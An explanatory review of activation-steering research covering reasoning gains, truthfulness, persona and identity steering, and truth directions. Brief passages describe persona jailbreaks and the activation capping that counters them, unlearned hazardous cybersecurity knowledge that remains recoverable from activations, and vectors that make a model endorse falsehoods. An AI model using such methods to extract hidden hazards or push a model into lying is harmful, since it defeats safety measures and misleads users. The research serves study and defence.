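In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trained vector at the end of every layer and kept the model's weights frozen. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, without showing the model any worked solutions. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward only if it had the correct final answer inside a box. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely.

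These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, after training on other problems from the same set:

| Model | Without steering | Trained vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.08 | 70.36 | 76.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 73.84 | 78.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 79.89 | 86.49 |

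In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors achieved 92% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The test problems were new, so the vectors can't have done this by storing answers. Sinii and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights, so its effect can vary with the input. LoRA did better than the vectors in three of the four models, which suggests that adding the same vectors whatever the input somewhat limits the improvement.

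The starting score of 1.08% probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. Venhoff and colleagues used the most probable token at each step and had another language model judge the answers. Sinii and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem and counted correct answers only if they were in a box. Much of the rise to 70.36% may therefore come from finishing answers in the required format. The Instruct version, which started at 66.03%, is a better guide to how much the vectors improved the maths itself. It gained 21 points, the same gain as with full fine-tuning.

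### How the vectors raise the scores

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues followed up in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026) by training a vector at one layer at a time and testing each on six harder maths benchmarks. A vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised the average score from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning.

No later layer processes a vector added at the last layer, so the vector can only change how likely each token is. This vector mainly favoured "To" as the first word of the answer, as in "To solve this problem". When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" at the end of the prompt instead, they got about three quarters of the vector's gain. Since the word contains no mathematics, it must have started the model on a kind of answer that it could already write. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

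A vector one layer earlier worked mainly through the last feed-forward block. In Qwen, it promoted words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". It also promoted line breaks and the symbols that begin Python comments.

Some of the improvement came from making the models' choices less random. The main tests sampled each token according to its probability. When the unsteered models always chose the most probable token instead, Qwen's score rose from 14.3% to 24.8% and Llama's from 11.7% to 21.5%. With sampling, vectors at every layer raised Llama's score to 25.8%, so always choosing the most probable token gave about 70% of that gain without any vector.

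These findings do not explain how the best vectors in Qwen's middle layers reached about 40%, and the researchers have not worked it out.

### Testing the assumption

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning skills. But they adopt the "working assumption" that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains. Under that assumption, every successful vector counts as elicitation, even though the scores could have looked the same if the vectors had taught the models something new. The assumption is also open to doubt, since Hewitt trained a single vector that triggers a different task at each of four strengths.

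An independent test would first establish what the model can do without steering. Researchers could let it try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100, so a model with a low average score may still have the ability. Researchers would also have to read the model's reasoning, because it can guess the right answer when that answer is a small whole number.

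The test would also need a task that the model cannot have learned, such as arithmetic with an invented operation whose results come from a random table. If vectors trained in the same way enabled the model to perform that operation, the working assumption would be false. If they worked on GSM8K but not on the invented operation, the case for elicitation would be much stronger.

The number of trained values can't show whether steering added something new or brought out what the model already had, because there are enough of them to store a great deal of new information. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer makes about 131,000 numbers, or about two million bits at 16 bits each. Measuring how much information the training supplied, as Donoway and colleagues do for fine-tuning, would be more useful. Each reward indicates only whether an attempt was right, so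 it carries at most one bit.

### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The edit that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B in 2026 is easier to interpret because there is separate evidence of what Qwen could already do. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that the edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Zhi Wang and colleagues showed that the edit amounts to steering along a fixed direction by an amount that depends on the input.

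*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains how Astra found that direction. The unedited model hit its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems without reaching an answer. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with productive reasoning and a version that went round in circles. From the model's activations on these texts, it computed a mean-difference vector u, scaled to length 1, that points towards looping.

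For 64 neurons in each of two layers, Astra changed w, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. It replaced w with

w′ = w − α(u·w)u

The number u·w measures how far the neuron's vector points towards looping. If it is 0.5, an edit with α = 1 reduces it to zero, so the neuron no longer contributes to looping. Astra used α = 6, which changes it to −2.5. The neuron then pushes the model away from looping, more strongly the more active it is.

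On practice problems, this edit raised accuracy from about 9% to 55%, while an edit along a random direction reached 12.5%. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra did more than read the weights to find this edit. It also wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

The model already had the mathematical ability. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that with "thinking" mode off, the default, the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% under the same token limit. The edited model's 48.1% is within that range. Astra had removed an obstacle that appeared only in thinking mode.

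Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops, but the model's score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. We would expect this if steering can bring out an ability a model already has but cannot create a new one. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from one attempt on one very small model, and Astra was not allowed to train the changes by gradient descent.

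Other researchers have since improved on Astra's method. Barry used a standard optimisation technique to choose which neurons to change and by how much. With Astra's direction, this scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, which scored 50.9% in the same tests. With a direction made from Qwen's own output, it scored 47.8%. Zhi Wang and colleagues also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a better direction than real output did. They improved results further by training a second vector to set how strongly to push at each moment. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also combines a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the context. This beat using a fixed strength, and it matched or beat fine-tuning methods such as LoRA when labelled examples were scarce.

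### Reasoning at the right moment

A model may be able to check its work or abandon a bad approach but rarely do so when it would help. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) identified such behaviours as targets for steering, including backtracking, testing an idea on an example and bringing in outside knowledge.

Venhoff and colleagues then asked how much of a "thinking" model's advantage comes from using such behaviours at the right time. A thinking model is one that developers have trained to reason at length before it answers. The researchers compared nine thinking models with the base models that developers had made them from, using this procedure:

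1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories. To find the categories, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few recurring components.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector for the base model, using points where the two models would choose different next tokens.
3. The base model then wrote an answer while the thinking model processed the same text. When the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small trained network set the strength.

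They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

recovery = (steered score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

Some of their GSM8K results, as percentages, were:

| Base model | How developers trained the thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94 |
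| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | −3 |

Across three maths benchmarks, average recovery was about 76% for models trained purely by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models, which are trained to imitate solutions written by another, usually stronger, model. The researchers steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement learning models.

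Recovery depended on which vectors were added and when. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, adding the vector for a randomly chosen category reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Random vectors of the same length made the answers worse than the unsteered base model's. Steering at random positions reduced recovery to −8% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one.

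Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the distilled models' low recovery could instead be due to their own failure to find good vectors. In the two rows for Qwen2.5-32B, the base model reached 95.5% with one set of vectors and 78.4% with the other, so the lower score does not mean that it lacked the necessary maths. It might only have lacked the distilled model's way of solving the problems.

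The steered model also had help that an ordinary steering vector does not provide, because a thinking model chose when to intervene. These interventions might have carried enough information to dictate the answers, although the researchers argue that there were too few of them. Choosing one of 15 vectors can convey almost 4 bits, so 50 choices can convey nearly 200 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10. A better reason to doubt that the thinking model was passing on answers is that the distilled models intervened more often, on 12% to 24% of tokens, but helped much less.

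### Choosing between answers the model knows

Steering can also bring out facts. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, a method that identifies attention heads whose outputs differ between true and false answers, then shifts those outputs in the direction associated with true answers as the model generates text. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an early chat model, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

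One question in the benchmark asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A model has probably read both the familiar joke that they grow in your stomach and the fact that they pass through you. Steering can make the second answer more likely than the first. The method applies the same shifts for every question, and those shifts do not contain separate answers about seeds, history and law, so the correct answers must come from the model. The benchmark also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so some of the truthful answers may not contain a fact. Researchers therefore also measure how informative the answers are.

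More recent methods have similar aims. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into small changes to the weights. It did 9.8% better on truthfulness than the best steering method it was compared with, at the same level of performance on other tasks. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trained an honesty intervention for Gemma 3 1B on 800 pairs of template sentences, using only two contrasting words, which could hardly have taught the model many facts. The intervention changed the model's answers to everyday moral dilemmas much more effectively than prompting did, but such dilemmas test a model's choices rather than its ability to recall facts.

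### Triggering recall with a function vector

A function vector, a method Todd and colleagues described in 2023, makes a model carry out a task that would normally require examples in the prompt. To make a vector for naming capitals, a researcher gives the model many prompts such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" and records the outputs of its attention heads at the last token. The researcher averages each head's outputs over the prompts, then adds the averages from the few heads that matter most for the task.

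Adding a vector that represents the relation between a country and its capital at the end of a prompt that contains only "Chile:" can make the model answer "Santiago". The same vector can produce "Nairobi" when the prompt is "Kenya:", with the model supplying the particular city in each case.

Steering with a function vector can make a model state particular facts, and the same vector can bring out a different fact for each subject. This makes it less likely that Bas and Novak got poor results for Marie Curie because vectors cannot activate factual knowledge. Their vector came from prompts about acting as Curie, whereas a function vector comes from prompts in which the model is already retrieving a particular kind of fact.

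The same vector cannot supply a fact the model lacks. If the prompt named a newly invented country, the model might still produce a plausible capital, but only by guessing.

### Why hallucination is easy to amplify

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about names it knew, or invent details about unfamiliar names when it would otherwise have refused.

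The researchers found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. The same directions affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that chat training reused an existing mechanism. Steering also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Steering can therefore interfere with a model's recall as well as its willingness to answer.

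Suppose a user asks when a fictitious cricketer was born. Without steering, the model replies that it does not recognise the name. If a vector makes the model treat the name as familiar, the model may answer "1987", because that is a plausible birth year for a cricketer. The vector does not need to contain the date, and the model has learned nothing about the cricketer.

This helps explain why Bas and Novak could raise hallucination scores by more than 60 points but did badly with public figures. Almost any invented birth year counts as a hallucination, but Marie Curie has only one correct birth year. A vector can increase hallucination just by making the model less likely to answer "I don't know", and the model can then fill in details from what it has learned about similar people. Bas and Novak did not check whether their vector worked this way, and incoherent text may also have raised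 their scores.

The difference between lacking knowledge and not using it also matters when developers try to remove dangerous information from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone "unlearning", further training meant to make them forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so someone with access to such a model's activations might be able to recover it.

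## Can steering make a model play a particular person or role?

Steering can change a model's style and stated identity, but no study has shown that it can make a model play a particular person accurately. A model asked to play Marie Curie might write like a scientist of her time but still introduce itself as an AI, or introduce itself as Curie but give the wrong year for her first Nobel Prize. To play her well, it would also have to get the facts of her life right, stay consistent across answers, and show no knowledge of events after her death in 1934.

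Roleplay therefore has three levels: manner of speech, claimed identity, and the character's knowledge and consistency. A model can succeed at one and fail at another, so each needs its own test. Bas and Novak gave each public figure a single trait score, so readers can't tell from it at which level the steered model failed.

### Manner of speech

Steering a single neuron can sometimes change a character's manner. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) studied a "distant crush", a chatbot character who is guarded, inconsistent and only sometimes warm. They compared Qwen3.5-4B's activations on guarded and eager replies and selected one neuron in layer 9. Increasing its activation made the character more distant. Three language models rated this effect as stronger than those of randomly selected neurons, and blind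 comparisons by people supported the finding. The comparison with random neurons matters because many published single-neuron methods have proved fragile or nonspecific, as Chawla and Dhiman note.

Steering can also change a model's manner without changing its identity. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find recurring components, or features, in Gemma 3 4B as it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They steered the model with one feature at a time. Some features made the text more formal, childlike or gritty. Others gave a character the habits of an AI assistant, such as repeatedly offering to help, without changing the character's identity. A few made the model step out of its role and discuss how it would play it.

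In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model behave like a human user. Developers test chatbots on simulated users, but a language model playing the user tends to be too wordy, cooperative and persistent. The researchers sampled 720 real conversations and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one, first from the user's point of view and then from the assistant's. They averaged the differences between the two sets of activations to get a user-role vector.

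This vector had a large effect on style. When the model wrote a request for help with a task, adding the vector raised its resemblance to real users from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, and subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. For a request about flat-pack furniture, the model wrote two short sentences with the vector added, but a paragraph about checking the parts against the diagram with it subtracted.

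The vector was less successful at reproducing what users do. In one test, the model read real conversations and had to predict when the user would give up. At the highest strength, it predicted that users would give up in 67% of conversations, up from 48%, but it picked the right moment in only 4.4% of them, the same as without steering. In another, it played a confused student talking to a maths tutor, and Jeong and colleagues compared its messages with those of real students:

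| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Real students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of writing style (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 2.33 | |
| Similarity of interaction style (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.13 | |
| Messages expressing doubt | 39.4% | 57.2% | 33.7% |
| Messages containing a mistake | 12.7% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Messages showing a misunderstanding | 3.6% | 18.9% | 21.5% |

Steering made misunderstandings about as common as they are among real students, but it exaggerated doubt and mistakes. It also made individual students less distinct. When the prompt described how a particular student wrote, strong steering made the model more like a typical user and lowered its overall similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20.

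### Claimed identity

The best-known early example of steering a model's identity is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic briefly released to the public in 2024. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers modified activations related to the Golden Gate Bridge, after which the model's answers focused on the bridge. The model would even describe itself as the bridge. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) reports a vector related to whether a model recognises its own writing. Steering with this vector could make the model claim to be something it was not.

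Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the identities available to a model more systematically. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and made a vector for each role as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Combining these with 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
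3. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers.

They then looked for the directions along which these role vectors differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the most important direction had fantastical characters such as ghosts and bards at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The model's default character, the helpful AI assistant, was near the consultant end.

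Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as

v = average activation as the Assistant − average of the role vectors

To test this, the researchers chose 50 roles that models usually play while still calling themselves AIs. When the unsteered Qwen model was told it was a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. As an economist, the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama adopted human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma more often adopted nonhuman ones. Very strong steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

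In these tests, the prompt supplied the role, and the vector made the model less likely to keep its usual identity. The model then made up Alex Carter, much as it might make up a birth year for a cricketer it doesn't know. Carter has no real biography, so his story can only be tested for consistency. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the model, as Carter, would name the same home town twenty questions later.

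They also used the axis to keep models in their default character, with a form of input-dependent steering called activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, h·v measures how far the activation h points towards the Assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h·v. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v when h·v is 3 and nothing when h·v is above 5. People sometimes try to get harmful answers by giving the model a new persona in the prompt. Capping several layers at once reduced such answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks, one of which tests general knowledge. So an engineer can control which character a model plays without noticeably damaging what it knows.

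The largest collection of steered identities is the Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, a website from October 2026. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B's feed-forward blocks, the project added the neuron's fixed output vector to the residual stream and asked the model "Who are you?", then repeated the test with the vector subtracted. Adding the vector of one neuron in layer 7 made the model reply, "I am a smallpox virus." In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI.

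These pushes were large, starting at 1.25 times the residual stream's typical length and reduced only if the reply was incoherent. Another 35,074 replies were off topic, so strong pushes made the model lose the topic about as often as they gave it a new identity. The Neuron Persona Library gives no figures for random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how many of the personas depend on the particular neuron. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no human has checked them. In a rerun of 580 clear personas with the prompts grouped differently, 536 appeared again.

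The main limit for roleplay is that the creators asked only one question. The results show that many different vectors can change a model's answer about its identity, but not whether the model can stay in the role. A model that calls itself a smallpox virus might go on to describe its victims and its eradication, or it might answer the next question as an ordinary assistant.

### Does an expert's role bring expertise?

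Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025), in *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, tested whether vectors for 29 roles, most of them occupations, improved a model's answers in the matching field. For each role, they averaged the model's activations on 128 requests that someone in that role might make, then subtracted the average for 128 general requests. The chemist vector therefore represents what chemists might ask about, since it was not made from a model answering as a chemist.

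The researchers tested seven models on 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. These are some of the results for Qwen-7B-Chat, using the better of two steering strengths:

| Vector | Subject | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | Maths | 24% | 30% |
| Software engineer | Computing and electrical engineering | 46% | 51% |
| Doctor | Medicine | 62% | 65% |
| Lawyer | Law | 54% | 56% |
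| Chemist | Natural science | 43% | 45% |
| Psychologist | Psychology | 66% | 66% |

The reported gains are probably too high, because Potertì and colleagues made versions of each vector at many layers and token positions, chose the one that scored best in the role's own subject, and reported its score on the same questions. If a hundred vectors containing no mathematical skill each changed the maths score by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the best would typically gain about 6 points, as the mathematician's vector did.

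Another problem with the maths result is that each question had four options, so a score of 24% is no better than guessing. The vectors for geneticists and chemists also raised the maths score to 29%, although they raised natural science by only one or two points. Still, the effects varied by subject. The mathematician's vector raised computing and electrical engineering from 46% to 51%, though the researchers had not selected it for that, and lowered psychology from 66% to 57%.

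Nor did better answers require the model to take on the role. The researchers asked models what a meaningless symbol represented while adding each vector that had improved a score. With a chemist's vector, for example, Llama 3.1 8B described the symbol as a chemical structure. Only 1,094 of 6,810 helpful vectors, or 16%, produced an answer that Claude 3.5 Haiku judged relevant to the role. These figures come from a preprint, and the researchers later published a version with the more cautious title *Can Role Vectors Affect LLM Behaviour?*

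Other work on roles also measures general performance. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) reports that steering with role-related features raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of common sense from 31.9% to 39.8%. *BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages vectors for several professional personas, such as an environmentalist and a creative professional, and adds the result at one layer. When Llama 3.1 8B had to list things that fit a description, this raised its originality score from 2.57 to 4.53 out of 5, while a prompt that described several roles raised it only to 3.10. So a vector can draw useful behaviour from a role better than a prompt does. But neither study tested what a character knows about its own life. Any improvement in a model's answers would also be elicitation, since the vectors did not come from the correct answers.

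### Is a person more than one direction?

Bas and Novak's results with public figures may have been weak because no single direction represents a whole person. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) propose that a model's character at any moment is a combination of activations along several persona vectors. They also suggest that many characters a model can play may lack a profile stable enough to count as a persona.

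Zai and colleagues found that even two traits may not combine simply. They scored more than 2,100 fictional characters on Jung's eight styles. To make a vector for a pair of styles, they compared the ten characters with the highest combined scores with the ten with the lowest. They then tried to rebuild it from the separate vectors for the two styles. These approximated it better than the vectors for unrelated pairs did, but didn't account for a substantial part of it. So adding up vectors for a list of Curie's traits is unlikely to make a model play Curie.

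However, this doesn't explain why a single vector would fail. If the Curie persona were a combination of directions a, b and c, an engineer could add 2a + 3b + c, which is itself one vector. Pai and colleagues combined vectors this way to steer with several personas at once. A constant vector is inadequate only if the right combination changes during the conversation, for example if the model needs one vector when the user asks about radium and another when the user asks about Curie's daughters. Constant steering has the same difficulty with facts.

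### Or was the vector a poor one?

The other explanation is that a mean-difference vector at one layer is a poor way to make a model play a named person. Roles differ most in how far they are from the default Assistant, so a vector made by comparing Curie with a neutral assistant could mostly represent leaving the Assistant role and talking like a scientist. Bas and Novak may have made theirs this way.

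Suppose one coordinate measures how far the model has left the Assistant role, another how much it sounds like a scientist, and a third anything specific to Curie. If the difference between Curie and a neutral assistant is (5, 3, 1), the steering vector's length is about 5.9. If the text becomes incoherent when the vector is longer than 6, the engineer can hardly scale it up, and the part specific to Curie stays close to 1. Comparing Curie with other scientists might instead give (0, 0, 1), which the engineer could multiply by 6. A prompt or a second vector could then take the model out of the Assistant role.

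The choice of layer may matter too. Danilov and colleagues counted the features that distinguished the Assistant, roleplay and storytelling at three of Gemma's 34 layers. Features for tone rose from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17, then fell to 36 at layer 22. Features for concepts, such as animals or teaching, rose from 2 to 24 and then to 42. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 of Llama's 32, about as deep as Gemma's layer 17. If Llama is similar, they added their vectors where features for tone were already well developed but many features for concepts had yet to appear. But steering later leaves fewer layers to process the change, and steering Gemma at layer 29 had little effect on the text.

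Beaglehole and colleagues offer some evidence that better methods can steer a model towards more targets. They trained a nonlinear classifier at each layer to recognise a concept, extracted the direction that most affected its predictions, and added these directions at every layer. This let them switch a model from one human language to another, from one programming language to another, and from one meaning of an ambiguous term to another. Earlier methods based on contrasting examples failed on some of these targets. Trained vectors also did far better than mean-difference vectors on persona traits in the model that Bas and Novak used.

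The poor-vector explanation has more support so far, but the evidence for it comes from traits, concepts and general roles. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have steered a model towards named people, using trained vectors or vectors at several layers, and then checked the accuracy of the resulting biographies. The closest work on named people, such as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), creates historical personas with prompts and fine-tuning.

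A study could settle much of this by training vectors on conversations in which Curie discusses her research, then asking the steered model about her childhood. If the training examples left out the tested facts, any correct answers would have to come from the model. If vectors at every layer produced correct answers and a mean-difference vector at one layer did not, the single vector's failure would be due to the steering method. If vectors at every layer only made the model sound convincingly like Curie, while a prompt with no biographical details got it to state the facts, that would be much stronger evidence that constant steering cannot make a model play a particular person.

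## Can steering make a model accept or deny a particular statement?

Steering can make a model call a false statement true or a true one false. The same vector can do this for many statements because it supplies only the verdict on whatever statement is in the prompt. Vectors added at the name of a person or place can also supply part of the content, such as a new profession or location. In these experiments the model already knows the person, place or property involved, so the vector can add the link between them. It is much less clear whether a steered model will reason from the new claim and defend it, because the main tests of this used prompts and changes to the weights, not steering vectors.

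### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In 2023, Turner and colleagues tried to change a single fact in GPT-2-XL with Activation Addition. Halfway through the model's 48 layers, they subtracted its activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They added the resulting vector at a strength of 10 while the model continued the prompt "To see the eiffel tower, people flock to".

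All three published continuations named Paris without steering. With steering, one sent visitors to the Vatican, one to Florence and one to the French Quarter of New Orleans. The Florence text came closest to the intended fact, because it went on to treat Rome as the same city. The vector moved the text away from Paris and toward Rome, but it did not give the model a stable new location for the tower.

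Turner and colleagues also picked the best of three attempts for their demonstrations, and they found that slight variations on this demonstration worked much less well. The examples don't show whether the steered model would still have placed the Louvre in Paris.

The two sentences are identical until their last word, and a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's therefore gives zero everywhere except at "Rome" and "France". That last word is the eighth token, and the eighth token of the prompt is the comma after "tower". The intervention therefore added only one vector, the activations at "Rome" minus those at "France", at that comma.

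The vector might still have linked Rome to the tower, because the activations at "Rome" depend on the words before it. Or it might only have favoured Italian topics over French ones. Testing a vector made from "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in France" would help distinguish these explanations. If it worked equally well at making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the original vector didn't need to contain anything about the tower.

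Other examples by Turner and colleagues show that steering can convey a concept without the proposition. They subtracted "People live in Berkeley" from "Dragons live in Berkeley" and added the result to a prompt that thanked someone for a question. The model wrote about moving to Berkeley for the weather and owning "a large dragon collection", but did not claim that dragons live there. With a vector made from "Bush did 9/11 because" minus a blank space, the model said Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison instead of Hawaii. The phrase mentions neither Obama nor a birthplace, so a model can state a new falsehood whose content did not come from the vector.

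Stoehr, Du and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. Their example is a model that continues "Rome is in" with "France". A successful intervention should be able to switch the answer between "France" and "Italy" in either direction, leave other tokens unaffected, and change few activations. The Eiffel Tower vector changed few activations, but three continuations are not enough to show that it meets the other two conditions.

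### A direction for truth

A more reliable method changes how the model judges a statement and leaves the statement's content alone. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, first identified which activations affect that judgement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which made the statement true. They copied activations from the true version into the false one, one layer and one token position at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

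Three groups of activations mattered: those at the name of the city, those at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark concentrated on the second group because it comes after the whole statement but before the answer.

They used the activations at that point to compute a mean-difference vector from false statements to true ones. In one version, they used statements about cities and the same statements with "not" added. Without the negated statements, the vector might represent something other than truth, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China". That association is present both in the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China" and in the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China", so using both kinds helps to cancel it out.

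The test statements were about something else, the meanings of Spanish words. For a false statement, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", Marks and Tegmark added the vector at the end of the statement. For a true one, they subtracted it. They measured success with

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. Suppose D is −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. If steering raises the false ones to 0.45, the effect is 0.85/1.0, or 0.85. At 1, the model treats false statements just as it normally treats true ones. The same calculation in reverse measures how well subtraction makes the model deny true statements.

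| Examples behind the vector | Type of vector | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "x is larger than y" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

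A vector made from statements about cities can hardly contain the meaning of "fruta". The prompt supplied the claim about the word's meaning, and the vector pushed the model towards accepting it. This effect is difficult to describe with Bas and Novak's two terms, because the vector applies the same general push to every statement, as a disposition might, but also determines which propositions the model accepts.

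The vector in the last row of the table had a large effect even though it had nothing to do with truth. It came from nonfactual text that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. In the Spanish test, true statements were also much more probable than false ones, with a correlation of 0.95 in the larger model, so part of the effect may come from making statements seem plausible. In other cases, the false statement is more probable. LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. Probes based only on likelihood did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

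Marks and Tegmark also note that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from similar properties such as being commonly believed. The experiment measured only the next word, so a model that labels "fruta means goat" as true might still translate "fruta" correctly a moment later.

### A truth probe can follow a persona without controlling the answer

A truth probe is a classifier that uses activations to estimate whether a model treats a statement as true. If a model's answers normally depended on the direction the probe reads, removing that direction should stop the model from endorsing falsehoods. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* by asking Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500.

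With this prompt, the models judged 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 to be true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true". But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. The readings of a probe at the position where the model answers correlated strongly with the answers (0.82 to 0.94), but this probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

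This is consistent with the finding that adding a truth vector changes answers, because more than one signal may affect whether a model accepts a statement. Suppose it accepts a statement when t + p is above zero, where t is a signal along the truth direction and p is a signal that comes directly from the persona. For some falsehood, the sum starts at −3. Adding a truth vector that raises t by 5 brings the sum to 2, so the model accepts the falsehood. A persona prompt that raises t by 0.5 and p by 5 brings the sum to 2.5, so the model accepts it in that case too. Undoing the persona's change to t removes only 0.5 of its total effect of 5.5, or about 9%, and the model still accepts the falsehood.

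So the truth direction can be used to control the verdict even if it isn't what usually causes it. Ghosh is less certain about this mechanism than about the persona's effect. The results also cover only linear probes, so the persona might act through a representation of truth that those probes miss.

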